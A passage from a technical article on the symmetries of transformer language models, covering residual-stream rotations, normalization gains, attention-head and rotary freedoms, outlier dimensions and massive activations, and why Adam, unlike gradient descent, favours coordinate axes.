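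*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) lists this scale as a symmetry. If everything written to the stream is multiplied by $g$, RMSNorm removes the factor before anything reads the stream. The small constant $\epsilon$ inside RMSNorm makes this symmetry only approximate, unless $\epsilon$ is multiplied by $g^2$. The rotation is exact with or without $\epsilon$.

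The 2023 paper's experiments use rotations throughout, so the mistake about full-rank maps does not affect them. But it matters for choosing measurements, because the angle between two residual stream vectors would depend on the choice of basis if arbitrary linear maps were allowed, whereas rotations preserve it.

### Folding in the gains and the mean

Most transformers have a gain vector $\gamma$ in each normalization layer, and the gain does depend on the axes. Take $x=(3,4)$ again, with $\gamma=(2,1)$. RMSNorm gives $(1.70,\,1.13)$. If we rotate first, apply RMSNorm with the same gain and rotate back, we get $(1.70,\,2.26)$.

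The remedy is to move the gain out of the normalization layer. Multiplying entry by entry by $\gamma$ is the same as multiplying by the diagonal matrix $D_\gamma$, and in a pre-norm transformer a weight matrix always comes next:

$$W\big(\gamma\odot N_0(x)\big)=(WD_\gamma)\,N_0(x),$$

where $N_0$ is RMSNorm without a gain. So we can replace $W$ with $WD_\gamma$ in every matrix that reads from this normalization layer and set the gains to 1. The function is the same, and what remains is the network of the proof. After a rotation, the reading matrix is $WD_\gamma R^\top$.

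If the gains stay where they are, much less freedom remains. In the rotated basis the gain would have to be $RD_\gamma R^\top$, which is usually not diagonal. For example, a 45-degree rotation gives

$$R\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}R^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix},$$

and a normalization layer has room for only one number per coordinate. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that the only rotations that fit this format are signed permutations, provided no two coordinates have the same gains in all the normalization layers. Sweeney looked for such coincidences in five public RMSNorm models. Single layers had up to 345 coordinates with tied values, but no pair of coordinates was tied in every layer.

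The stored weights of an RMSNorm model are symmetric under signed permutations of the coordinates. Folding in the gains leaves the model's function unchanged but extends this discrete symmetry to a continuous one that includes all rotations. This matters to people who work with the weights, because a list of important coordinates survives a signed permutation but becomes meaningless after a general rotation. Since folding takes place after training, it doesn't show whether the gains help to single out coordinates while the network learns.

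LayerNorm has two more pieces. Its bias $\beta$ is easy, because $W\beta$ can join the bias of the next layer. The mean subtraction takes more work. Written as a matrix, it is

$$C=I-\frac1d\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top,$$

and LayerNorm without gain and bias is just RMSNorm applied to $Cx$.

A rotation commutes with $C$ only if it maps the all-ones vector to itself or to its negative. This is a small restriction. In GPT-2 Small, where $d=768$, rotations of the stream have 294,528 free parameters, and those that meet this condition have 293,761. The restriction also doesn't favour any coordinate, because the all-ones direction makes the same angle with every axis.

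*SliceGPT* removes even this restriction. Every layer that reads from the stream depends on it only through $Cx$, so the part of the stream along the all-ones direction has no effect and can be removed. Ashkboos and colleagues do this by multiplying the embedding and the output matrices of all blocks by $C$. The position vectors and output biases must also be multiplied by $C$. The stream then always has mean zero, so LayerNorm's mean subtraction does nothing. RMSNorm can therefore replace LayerNorm, which allows any rotation.

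Sweeney's measurements show how much the order of these steps matters. Flipping the signs of randomly chosen coordinates is a rotation in the sense used here, and it leaves an RMSNorm model's output unchanged even with the gains in place. In GPT-2, with LayerNorm unchanged, the same flips changed the output scores by up to 106, because the mean of a vector with flipped signs is mostly unrelated to the original mean. Permitted relabelings changed the scores of seven tested models by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error.

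### Post-norm models

Folding works because in a pre-norm transformer the normalized vector goes only to weight matrices. The original transformer and BERT, a widely used language model that Google released in 2018, normalize after the addition instead:

$$y_i=N\Big(x_i^{l-1}+\sum_{\text{heads}}h_i\Big),\qquad x_i^l=N\big(y_i+\text{FF}(y_i)\big),$$

where FF is the feed-forward layer. Here the output of the normalization layer is itself the stream. It goes to the weight matrices of the next block and also straight along the skip connection. The weight matrices could absorb the gain, but the skip connection has no matrix to absorb it, so the gain has to stay.

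A rotation of BERT's stream would therefore have to turn each diagonal gain matrix into another diagonal matrix, and in general only signed permutations do this. LayerNorm's mean subtraction also rules out flipping the signs of individual coordinates. The remaining exact symmetries are permutations of the coordinates, with or without flipping all the signs at once. If all the signs are flipped, the biases $\beta$ change sign too. Sweeney proves this for both pre-norm and post-norm blocks, as long as the normalization keeps its gains. Randomly permuting the coordinates changed BERT's scores by at most 0.00002.

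One could freely rotate a post-norm transformer with RMSNorm and no gains, since $N_0(R(x+z))=RN_0(x+z)$. The position of the normalization layer is therefore not enough to cause the problem. The same problem appears in pre-norm models that apply normalization with a gain to a block's output before adding it to the stream. One could still rotate such networks by replacing each gain with a full matrix, but the original architecture does not have that operation.

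BERT's architecture privileges the coordinate axes of the residual stream through its normalization gains. Nearly all recent language models are pre-norm, and their architecture singles out no coordinate once the gains are folded into the weights.

### Inside an attention head

Attention heads have still more freedom than the stream. The score between two tokens depends only on the dot product of a query and a key. Take any invertible $d_h\times d_h$ matrix $M$ and replace $W_Q$ with $MW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $M^{-\top}W_K$, where $M^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse. Then

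$$(Mq_i)\cdot(M^{-\top}k_j)=q_i^\top M^\top M^{-\top}k_j=q_i\cdot k_j.$$

For example, $q=(1,2)$ and $k=(3,1)$ have the dot product 5. With $M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, a shear rather than a rotation, the query becomes $(3,2)$ and the key becomes $(3,-2)$. The dot product is still $9-4=5$. If the head has query and key biases, they change together with the weights.

The values have a separate freedom of the same size. Replace $W_V$ with $MW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_OM^{-1}$, this time with a new $M$. The attention weights are single numbers, so the matrix passes through the weighted average:

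$$W_OM^{-1}\sum_jA_{ij}\,Mv_j=W_O\sum_jA_{ij}\,v_j.$$

Stretching and shearing are allowed within an attention head but not in the residual stream, because these equations have no normalization layer between query and key or between value and output. In GPT-2 Small, each head has two free $64\times64$ matrices. Across 144 heads, that is about 1.2 million parameters that can change without affecting the model's behaviour.

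Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the angle between two query vectors is not a property of the function the network computes. The shear above, for instance, leaves $(1,0)$ unchanged and turns $(0,1)$ into $(1,1)$. These two perpendicular queries are then 45 degrees apart, but every attention score is the same as before. Cosine similarity between queries therefore partly measures an arbitrary choice made in training. The products $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_OW_V$ do not have this problem, because $M$ cancels in both. Theus and colleagues use them as the standard description of a head.

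Coordinates can be rotated only within a single head. Mixing value coordinates from two heads would change the output, because the heads multiply their values by different attention weights. Whole heads can be reordered, since the layer adds up their outputs. The architecture therefore distinguishes one head's space from another's, but not the coordinates within a head.

In many newer models, several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that all heads in such a group must share the same value rotation, so there are only as many independent value rotations as key-value heads.

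### Rotary position encoding

GPT-2 adds a position vector to the residual stream at the start, so the basis inside its attention heads can be changed freely. Llama 2 and gpt-oss instead use rotary position encoding, which applies position inside each head and removes most of the freedom to change the basis shared by queries and keys.

The method groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs. For a token at position $i$, it turns pair number $m$ by the angle $i\omega_m$, where the speed $\omega_m$ is fixed in advance and differs from pair to pair. Let $\Theta_i$ be the matrix that performs all these turns. The score is then based on

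$$(\Theta_iq_i)\cdot(\Theta_jk_j)=q_i^\top\,\Theta_{j-i}\,k_j,$$

which depends on position only through the distance between the tokens. If we now insert $M$ as before, the middle of the expression becomes $M^\top\Theta_{j-i}M^{-\top}$. For this to equal $\Theta_{j-i}$ at every distance, $M$ has to commute with all the turns.

That rules out mixing different pairs, because the mixed content would have to turn at two speeds at once. Within a pair, $M$ must commute with plane rotations, so it has the form

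$$\begin{pmatrix}a&-b\\b&a\end{pmatrix},$$

a turn combined with a scale. Even a reflection within a pair fails, since it reverses the direction of turning. With $d_h=64$ there are 32 pairs with two free numbers each, which makes 64 free parameters where GPT-2's heads have 4,096. (If two pairs had the same speed, they could mix, and the freedom would be larger.)

Yao and colleagues point out that angles between queries are still not meaningful after this reduction. Stretching one pair of coordinates but not another changes the angles, and the keys can compensate to keep the attention scores the same. *GaugeQuant*, which looks for rotations that make a model easier to compress, considers only the 32 rotations and does not use them because they are too few to help. The rotary step does not apply to the values, so it does not reduce the freedom between value and output. *Functional Equivalence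 in Attention* (2026) confirms this in its description of the symmetries of rotary attention.

Rotary encoding therefore privileges the plane spanned by each pair of coordinates, but no particular axes within that plane. It also fixes the order of the pairs, because the architecture rotates each one at a different speed, so swapping two pairs is not a symmetry, unlike swapping two hidden neurons. The fifth pair, for example, rotates at the same speed in every training run of a given architecture, although it may not learn the same role each time.

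A single network can undergo all these changes together. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) checks this for a whole block with a rotated stream, orthogonal maps inside the heads and permuted feed-forward neurons, where RMSNorm has a single scale. The changes don't interfere because the stream's rotation cancels before it reaches a query or a hidden neuron.

### Rotating a trained model

The rotation symmetry holds for random weights, trained weights and weights with enormous outliers, because its derivation doesn't depend on how the weights came about. Trained transformers do have a few stream coordinates with extreme values, and this has led to a misunderstanding. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Guda describes the symmetry correctly but then adds that "that's not the way trained models work". Read literally, this wrongly implies that rotating a trained model's residual stream along with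 its weights changes what the model computes.

Elhage and colleagues tested this on a model they had trained, which had about 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream coordinates. It used RMSNorm with a single learned scale, so no per-coordinate gains had to be folded into the weights. Some of its coordinates had extreme values. One proposed explanation was that the model relied on the standard axes because computers store numbers with limited precision. Small features can get lost in rounding when they share a coordinate with much larger ones, so keeping them apart might help.

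The researchers multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, then measured the loss again. The rotation spread the extreme values over all 1,280 coordinates but had almost no effect on the model's predictions. The original loss was about 3.02 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). The rotated models were slightly worse on average, but the differences were much smaller than those between training runs with different seeds.

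The test shows that the finished model doesn't depend on its standard axes when it runs. It can't rule out that rounding affects the gradients during training, so Elhage and colleagues ran separate experiments on that. The outliers show that training doesn't end at a random one of the network's rotated copies, since copies with a few very large coordinates are unusual. All the copies compute the same function, so the explanation has to come from the training process.

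Engineers now use the symmetry to remove the outliers, which cause problems for quantization. Quantizing a language model means storing its numbers with only a few bits each, so that running it takes less memory and computation. Four bits allow 16 different values. If the largest entry of a vector is 60 and the values are evenly spaced between $-60$ and $60$, they are about 8 apart, and every entry between roughly $-4$ and $4$ is rounded to the same number. One outlier can therefore erase most of the information in the vector.

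*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) folds the gains into the neighbouring weights and then rotates the stream with a randomized Hadamard matrix. Every entry of this matrix is $\pm 1/\sqrt d$, so it spreads each old coordinate evenly over all the new ones. In Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 stream coordinates, an isolated value of 60 contributes about 0.94 in magnitude to each new coordinate. The rotation removed the clear outliers from the inputs to a feed-forward layer of this model.

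Within each attention head, QuaRot merges a rotation between value and output into $W_V$ and $W_O$. Rotary encoding prevents this for queries and keys, so QuaRot rotates them while the model runs, after the position step. It also rotates the hidden neurons of the feed-forward layers at run time, because that rotation cannot pass back through the activation function. With weights, activations and stored keys and values all at four bits, Llama 2 70B kept 99 percent of its accuracy on standard tests, and its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose by at most 0.47. This drop in performance comes from rounding to four bits. With six or eight bits, the quantized Llama 2 models performed as well as the originals.

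## Outlier dimensions and how to detect a privileged basis

The extreme values in a trained transformer's residual stream mostly occur in the same few coordinates across tokens. Researchers call these coordinates outlier dimensions. They are surprising given the rotation symmetry, because a large feature with a random direction would spread across all the coordinates. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, each would typically hold $1/\sqrt{1280}$, or 2.8 percent, of the feature's length, so the feature would need a length of about 700 to put a value of 20 in a typical coordinate.

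### How researchers found the outliers

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found in *BERT Busters* that BERT depends heavily on a few weights. Two of BERT-base's 768 residual stream coordinates, 308 and 381, had unusually large normalization gains and biases in most layers. When the researchers set these gains and biases to zero in all 12 layers, 48 weights in total, BERT's loss on its training task of filling in hidden words rose from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to two random coordinates gave a loss of 2.31.

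Outlier dimensions in BERT are easy to explain, because BERT is a post-norm model whose LayerNorm gains already privilege the axes. But Kovaleva and colleagues saw a similar effect in GPT-2, where it is harder to explain because one can fold the gains into the weights that follow.

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found the outliers while trying to run large models with 8-bit numbers. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least 25 percent of layers and at 6 percent of token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a sequence of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in just six coordinates. Setting those coordinates to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for the same number of random coordinates.

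As models grew from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers jumped from 65 to 100 percent. The increase was gradual, however, when Dettmers and colleagues plotted the same data against perplexity instead of model size.

Small models have outliers too. Elhage and colleagues ran 131,072 tokens through their 200-million-parameter model and counted the coordinates that exceeded 6 at least once. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates did. This is many more than six outliers, mostly because a single large value is enough to meet this looser criterion.

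Any fixed threshold, including 6, also makes the result depend on the overall scale of the stream, which is arbitrary with RMSNorm. A better test for a privileged basis should ignore that scale, and Elhage and colleagues chose kurtosis.

### The kurtosis test

Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a set of numbers are. Here the numbers are the $d$ coordinates of one token's stream vector, with mean $\mu$:

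$$\kappa(x)=\frac{\frac1d\sum_k(x_k-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_k(x_k-\mu)^2\right)^2}.$$

Scaling the vector by $g$ multiplies the numerator and denominator by $g^4$, so the ratio doesn't change. The fourth power gives a single large entry much more weight than the smaller ones.

The test assumes that the basis is not privileged, so that every feature has a random direction. A random direction can be generated by drawing $d$ independent Gaussian numbers and rescaling the resulting vector to length 1, because a Gaussian cloud looks the same from every angle. The coordinates of a single feature therefore look like samples from a Gaussian. A stream vector is a weighted sum of features, and a weighted sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian whatever the weights. So the coordinates of the whole vector should also look Gaussian, with a kurtosis of 3. A kurtosis clearly above 3 contradicts the assumption.

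With 1,280 coordinates, the value for one token would scatter around 3 with a standard error of about 0.14. Elhage and colleagues averaged over many tokens.

To see how the test reacts to an outlier, take a vector with one coordinate at 20 and 1,279 coordinates drawn from a standard Gaussian. Its mean is close enough to zero to ignore. The average square and the average fourth power are roughly

$$\frac{1279+20^2}{1280}=1.31,\qquad \frac{3\cdot1279+20^4}{1280}=128,$$

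and the kurtosis is $128/1.31^2$, or about 74. Of the 128, the single outlier contributes 125.

A random rotation spreads the outlier across all coordinates, adding about $20/\sqrt{1280}=0.56$ in magnitude to each, while the Gaussian part stays Gaussian. Each coordinate is then a Gaussian sample with variance $1+0.56^2=1.31$. The largest is usually around 4, and the kurtosis is back to about 3.

Likewise, the trained model's kurtosis was far above 3 in its own basis and almost exactly 3 after a fixed random rotation. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) gives a related general result that a rotation that densely mixes all coordinates shrinks excess kurtosis by a factor of order $1/d$.

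Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, analyse the same simplified vector, one outlier plus Gaussian noise, and show that its kurtosis can grow in proportion to $d$. When the outlier is far larger than everything else, the kurtosis is close to $d$. A wider model can therefore have higher kurtosis just because it is wider, so comparisons between models of different widths need care.

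### What kurtosis misses

A kurtosis of 3 does not prove that a basis is unprivileged. If each coordinate holds its own feature and feature strengths follow a Gaussian distribution, the features align perfectly with the axes, yet the kurtosis is still 3. Elhage and colleagues mention this case but doubt that it is common, since they expect many features to be absent from most inputs.

Kurtosis can be below 3 when features align perfectly with the coordinates. If every coordinate holds a yes-or-no feature, stored as $+1$ or $-1$ with equal frequency, the kurtosis is 1, and a random rotation raises it to about 3. A departure from 3 in either direction is therefore evidence of a privileged basis.

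It is also a mistake to read too much into a high kurtosis, because a single coordinate can produce one. In the worked example, 1,279 of the 1,280 coordinates are pure noise with no preferred axes, yet the kurtosis is 74. Without the outlier, it is about 3. In real models, too, most of the variance lies outside the extreme coordinates. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest coordinate accounted for about 9 percent of the variance, averaged over the tested models, and the top five for about 19 percent.

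High kurtosis is weak evidence about whether an ordinary feature, such as "this text is in French", lies along an axis. A basis-aligned feature may never take an extreme value. Finding one requires testing what directions represent, as Bau and colleagues did when they compared single units with rotated directions in image networks.

### Massive activations

Some extreme values occur on only a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a value whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. In Llama 2 7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. The model's massive activations occurred only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break.

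These values hardly depend on the text. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with their averages at the layer where they first appear, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47, but setting them to zero made the perplexity too large to compute. The values therefore act like constants, although they are activations.

Massive activations are connected to attention sinks. A head's attention weights must add up to one even if no earlier token is relevant. When none is, many heads put most of their weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traced how massive activations attract this attention. The tokens that carry them get keys that match most queries, but their values are small, so the head adds little to the stream. Layers near the end of the network cancel the massive activations.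 In Llama 3.1 8B, *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) measured $-300.5$ in coordinate 788 in an early layer and $+299.75$ in the same coordinate in the last layer.

Unlike massive activations, outlier dimensions are large on most tokens, and the two often occur in different coordinates. Sun and colleagues used a version of the criterion from *LLM.int8()* and found 10 outlier dimensions in Llama 2 7B and 25 in the 13B model, none of which had a massive activation. The two can also share a coordinate. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that coordinate 1423 of Qwen3-235B exceeds 1,000 on the first token and is also large on most other tokens.

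Changing the attention mechanism can remove massive activations without removing outlier dimensions. Qiu and colleagues found outlier dimensions but no massive activations in the gpt-oss models, which give each head a learned alternative to attending to the first token. Kaul and colleagues saw the same pattern in kurtosis when they trained a 130-million-parameter model with a modified softmax whose weights may add up to less than one. Compared with the standard softmax, kurtosis on the first token fell from 515 to 175, while on the other tokens it stayed at about 140. Averaging kurtosis over all tokens would mix the two effects.

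### Frequent words, rescaling or artefact?

Many researchers believe that outlier dimensions have a function, but they disagree about what it is. One proposed function is tracking how common words are. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022), Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues found that the size of BERT's outlier coordinates on a token correlated with how often that token occurs in text like BERT's training data. The correlation was much stronger than for random coordinates, although it varied across layers.

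To test for a causal link, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting weights. For one model, they replaced many common words in the training text with rare ones. Removing that model's worst outlier lowered its accuracy on a language-understanding task by 2.4 points, compared with 12.7 and 31.8 points for the two models trained on normal word frequencies. However, the altered text also made the model worse overall, which they acknowledge could explain part of the difference.

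*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of a function for outlier dimensions. The paper covers the last layer of eight models. In Pythia-12B, 36 of that layer's 5,120 dimensions are outliers. The researchers gave this model 50,000 passages and compared its next-token predictions in three conditions.

| Last layer of Pythia-12B | Accuracy | Distinct tokens predicted |
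|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 43.0% | 7,504 |
| 36 outlier dimensions set to zero | 34.3% | 11,116 |
| All other coordinates set to zero | 4.7% | 195 |

With only the outlier dimensions left, the model predicted "the" more than 15,000 times. These dimensions always push the prediction towards common words, which is a sensible default because a few words make up a large share of any text. Even where the full model correctly predicted "States", they raised the score of "the" about as much as usual, and the other dimensions had to outweigh them.

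Five of the eight models worked this way, but in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, removing the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy by less than half a point. BERT showed the reverse effect, predicting common words more often without its outlier dimensions. However, the two studies differ in method as well as model. Puccetti and colleagues disabled coordinates throughout the network, while Macocco and colleagues changed only the last layer, and most of that layer's outlier dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers.

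Qiu and colleagues propose that outliers serve a different purpose, which depends on normalization. RMSNorm divides the whole vector by its root mean square, so one large coordinate makes all the others smaller. In the worked example, the outlier at 20 shrinks the other coordinates by 13 percent, and an outlier at 60 would roughly halve them. A network could use this to control how strongly the rest of the stream affects the next block.

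In their tests, capping the stream's values at 10 during training raised the final loss from 1.957 to 1.960. This model had a gate in its attention layers, which had already weakened its massive activations. Without the gate, caps of 100 or less made training fail. When they instead added a gate after each normalization layer, so that the network could rescale its activations directly, the largest values fell from 2,800 to 430 and the loss improved slightly. Rescaling thus seems useful, but a network can do it without such large outliers.

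Kaul and colleagues take the opposite view. They suspect that these coordinates are artefacts of the optimizer and correspond to no meaningful feature, because the same coordinates are extreme whatever the input. They also trained models with almost no outliers without making them perform worse. One such model, with 1.4 billion parameters, reached a perplexity of 13.3, compared with 13.4 for the ordinary model. This is good evidence that language models don't need outlier dimensions. Their argument that the coordinates are meaningless because they are always extreme is weaker, since a constant can be useful, for example as a default preference for common words.

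There is a similar dispute about massive activations. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) split the stream into a scratchpad and a protected channel that alone determines the prediction. If massive activations came from forcing one stream to serve both purposes, the protected channel should have stayed free of them. But in a model with 290 million parameters, an outlier formed there too, smaller than in a standard transformer but more concentrated on the first token. Vemula takes this as evidence that massive activations serve a function. However, all the models used the same optimizer, so the outlier could also be an optimizer artefact. Normalizing the queries and keys also removed the concentration on the first token without a noticeable loss in performance, which suggests that the model does not need it.

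### A useful direction on an arbitrary axis

Much of this disagreement goes away if one separates two questions: why the stream has a large component in some direction, and why that direction is a coordinate axis. Experiments that set coordinates to zero address only the question about direction. Zeroing coordinate $k$ removes the part of $x$ along the axis $e_k$. In a copy of the network rotated by $R$, the same intervention becomes

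$$R\big(x-(x\cdot e_k)\,e_k\big)=Rx-(Rx\cdot Re_k)\,Re_k.$$

Removing the direction $Re_k$ from the copy does exactly the same damage, even though that direction is spread over all the coordinates. Setting coordinate $k$ of the copy to zero would usually do very little damage.

The proposed functions don't need an axis either. In a rotated copy of the network, the rotated direction would still raise the scores of common words and enlarge the root mean square. The same is true of massive activations. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that one fixed coordinate in the input to a particular feed-forward layer switches them on. In a rotated copy with the gains folded in, the switch would be a direction instead of a coordinate.

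Per-coordinate gains are a possible exception. Qiu and colleagues found that the gain on an outlier dimension is often tiny, in one case 0.004 when most gains were near 1. The outlier can therefore increase the root mean square used for normalization, then be scaled to nearly zero before the next weight matrix. A gain vector can single out a direction this way only if it lies along a coordinate axis. But the weight matrices that follow could learn to suppress any direction, so alignment with an axis would be convenient but not necessary.

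Pythia-12B's training history also suggests that the function can exist without the outliers. After 500 training steps, the model already overpredicted words like "the" and "and", but it had only one outlier dimension in its last layer. Macocco and colleagues saw more outlier dimensions appear around steps 3,000 to 4,000, and removing them clearly reduced accuracy only later in training.

BERT can also replace its outlier coordinates. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both after fine-tuning the model (training it further on examples of a task), accuracy on one language-understanding test fell by 27.9 points. It fell by only 1.4 points when they disabled them before fine-tuning.

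The positions of the outlier coordinates are arbitrary. The original BERT model has outliers at 308 and 381, but Puccetti and colleagues found them at 218 and 674 in a BERT model trained from another seed. The starting weights may help determine the position, since two of their three smaller models with the same starting weights developed an outlier at 378.

However, it is not a coincidence that outliers lie on some coordinate axis. For a random unit vector in 1,280 dimensions, a coordinate of 0.5 would be 18 standard deviations from zero. Yet such alignment appears in repeated training runs, so something must treat coordinates separately during training.

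## Why Adam distinguishes coordinates and gradient descent does not

The optimizer is an obvious candidate for what treats the stream's coordinates separately during training, because its update formula can depend on the axes even when the network's function doesn't. Adam's formula depends on the axes, unlike that of gradient descent.

### Gradient descent in a rotated stream

An optimizer is rotation-equivariant if rotating the starting weights under a symmetry of the loss rotates the whole training path in the same way. To check this for the residual stream, collect all the transformer's weights in one long vector $\theta$. Rotating the stream by $R$ multiplies every column of the writing matrices and every row of the reading matrices by $R$, and leaves the other weights alone. On $\theta$ this acts as one very large matrix $T$, which is orthogonal because it only rotates separate pieces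 of the vector. If the normalization layers have no gain vectors, the loss on any batch of data satisfies

$$L(T\theta)=L(\theta).$$

Differentiating both sides gives $T^\top\nabla L(T\theta)=\nabla L(\theta)$. Since $T$ is orthogonal, this means

$$\nabla L(T\theta)=T\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

The gradient in the rotated network is therefore the rotated gradient.

Gradient descent with momentum keeps a decaying sum $m$ of past gradients and moves the weights against it:

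$$m_t=\beta m_{t-1}+\nabla L_t(\theta_{t-1}),\qquad \theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,m_t,$$

where $L_t$ is the loss on batch $t$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Start a second run from $T\theta_0$ with the same batches, and suppose that after $t-1$ steps it has weights $T\theta_{t-1}$ and momentum $Tm_{t-1}$. Its next momentum is $\beta Tm_{t-1}+T\nabla L_t(\theta_{t-1})=Tm_t$, and its next weights are $T\theta_{t-1}-\eta Tm_t=T\theta_t$. Both runs start with zero momentum, so by induction the second remains a rotated copy of the first at every step. Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024), in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, prove the same for any rotation of the weights, including rotations that change the loss function, provided the loss rotates along with the weights.

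If the starting weights in each matrix are independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance, a rotated start is exactly as likely as the original. Under gradient descent, every rotated copy of the trained network is therefore equally likely too. For a given input, the stream vector points in a uniformly random direction, and its kurtosis should be close to 3. In exact arithmetic, gradient descent is extremely unlikely to give this model an outlier dimension.

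The proof requires $T$ to be orthogonal. Inside an attention head, stretches and shears also leave the function unchanged, but a gradient descent step from the transformed weights can change the function differently. For example, a model with weights $a$ and $b$ might output $ab$ and have loss $\tfrac12(ab)^2$. With learning rate 0.1, one step from $(1,1)$ leads to $(0.9,0.9)$, with product 0.81. The weights $(2,0.5)$ compute the same function, but one step takes them to $(1.95,0.3)$, with product 0.585.

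### Where Adam depends on the axes

Adam's two running averages, of the gradient $g_t$ and of its elementwise square, are

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,g_t\odot g_t.$$

Both start at zero, so Adam corrects for their small early values and then divides one by the other, entry by entry:

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon},\qquad \hat m_t=\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t},\quad \hat v_t=\frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}.$$

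The average $m_t$ rotates with the gradient, as momentum does, but the gradient's elementwise square does not. For example, the gradient $(3,1)$ has the elementwise square $(9,1)$. The 45-degree rotation from the ReLU example turns the gradient into $(1.41,2.83)$, whose elementwise square is $(2,8)$. Applying the same rotation to $(9,1)$ gives $(5.66,7.07)$, so the result depends on whether we square or rotate first.

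On the first step the corrections make $\hat m_1=g_1$ and $\hat v_1=g_1\odot g_1$, so Adam divides each entry of the gradient by its own absolute value. Apart from the tiny $\epsilon$, only the signs remain. With the gradient $(3,1)$, the first step is $-\eta(1,1)$, which changes both weights equally. In the rotated basis, both entries of the gradient are again positive, so the step there is also $-\eta(1,1)$. Rotating it back gives

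$$-\eta\,R^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=-\eta\begin{pmatrix}\sqrt2\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

which changes only the first weight. The two networks computed the same function before the step, and in general they no longer do afterwards. Gradient descent would have moved along $(3,1)$ in both cases.

Applying a signed permutation to the weights reorders Adam's steps and flips their signs in the same way. If we reorder the weights, each weight keeps its two averages and takes the same steps as before, with only its index changed. If we flip a weight's sign, its gradient and $m$ change sign while $v$ stays the same, so its step changes sign too. For example, swapping two weights and flipping one sign turns the gradient $(3,1)$ into $(-1,3)$. The first step is then $-\eta(-1,1)$, and undoing the flip and the swap gives $-\eta(1,1)$, the same first step as in the original run.

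Adam's first step changes every coordinate by $\pm\eta$, so the possible first steps point to the corners of a cube. For Adam to be equivariant under a rotation, the rotation must map every corner to a corner, and only signed permutations do this. Adam therefore distinguishes the axes from other directions, but not from one another. If the stream coordinates were reordered at the start of training, any outlier would move with its coordinate. This is consistent with the finding that outliers appear at different positions in separately trained BERT models.

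### Which optimizers are equivariant

Adam is one of many optimizers that adapt their step sizes to the gradient. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, determines which of these optimizers are rotation-equivariant in a simpler setting, where a model uses two weight matrices $U$ and $V$ only through the product $UV^\top$. Replacing them with $UQ$ and $VQ$, for any rotation $Q$, leaves the product unchanged. The gradient $G$ with respect to either matrix becomes $GQ$, so an equivariant update rule $\Phi$ must satisfy $\Phi(GQ)=\Phi(G)Q$.

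For rules that use only the current gradient, this holds exactly when the rule has the form

$$\Phi(G)=H(GG^\top)\,G,$$

where $H$ may be any matrix that depends on $GG^\top$ alone. The entries of $GG^\top$ are dot products between rows of the gradient, which a rotation doesn't change. The converse takes two steps. First, a row of the update cannot point outside the space spanned by the gradient's rows. Reflecting everything outside that space leaves $G$ unchanged but would reverse that part of the update, so the part must be zero. Second, any two gradients with the same $GG^\top$ differ only by a rotation, so an equivariant rule has to apply the same $H$ to both.

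Whether an optimizer that takes the steepest step of a fixed size distinguishes coordinates depends on how it measures size. Adam's first step is the steepest one when size means the largest absolute entry, which depends on the basis. For the vector $(3,1)$ it is 3, and after the 45-degree rotation it is 2.83. Muon, a recent optimizer for weight matrices, measures a step by its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Rotations don't change this value, so Muon doesn't distinguish coordinates.

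Update rules that also use past gradients need separate proofs. Singh proves that four common optimizers are equivariant and shows that five others are not. The table also gives the optimizers' average errors in an experiment on recovering a hidden matrix.

| Optimizer | How it forms its step | Equivariant? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | follows the gradient, with or without momentum | yes | 0.13 |
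| Scalar-Adam | Adam with one average squared gradient shared by all weights | yes | 0.20 |
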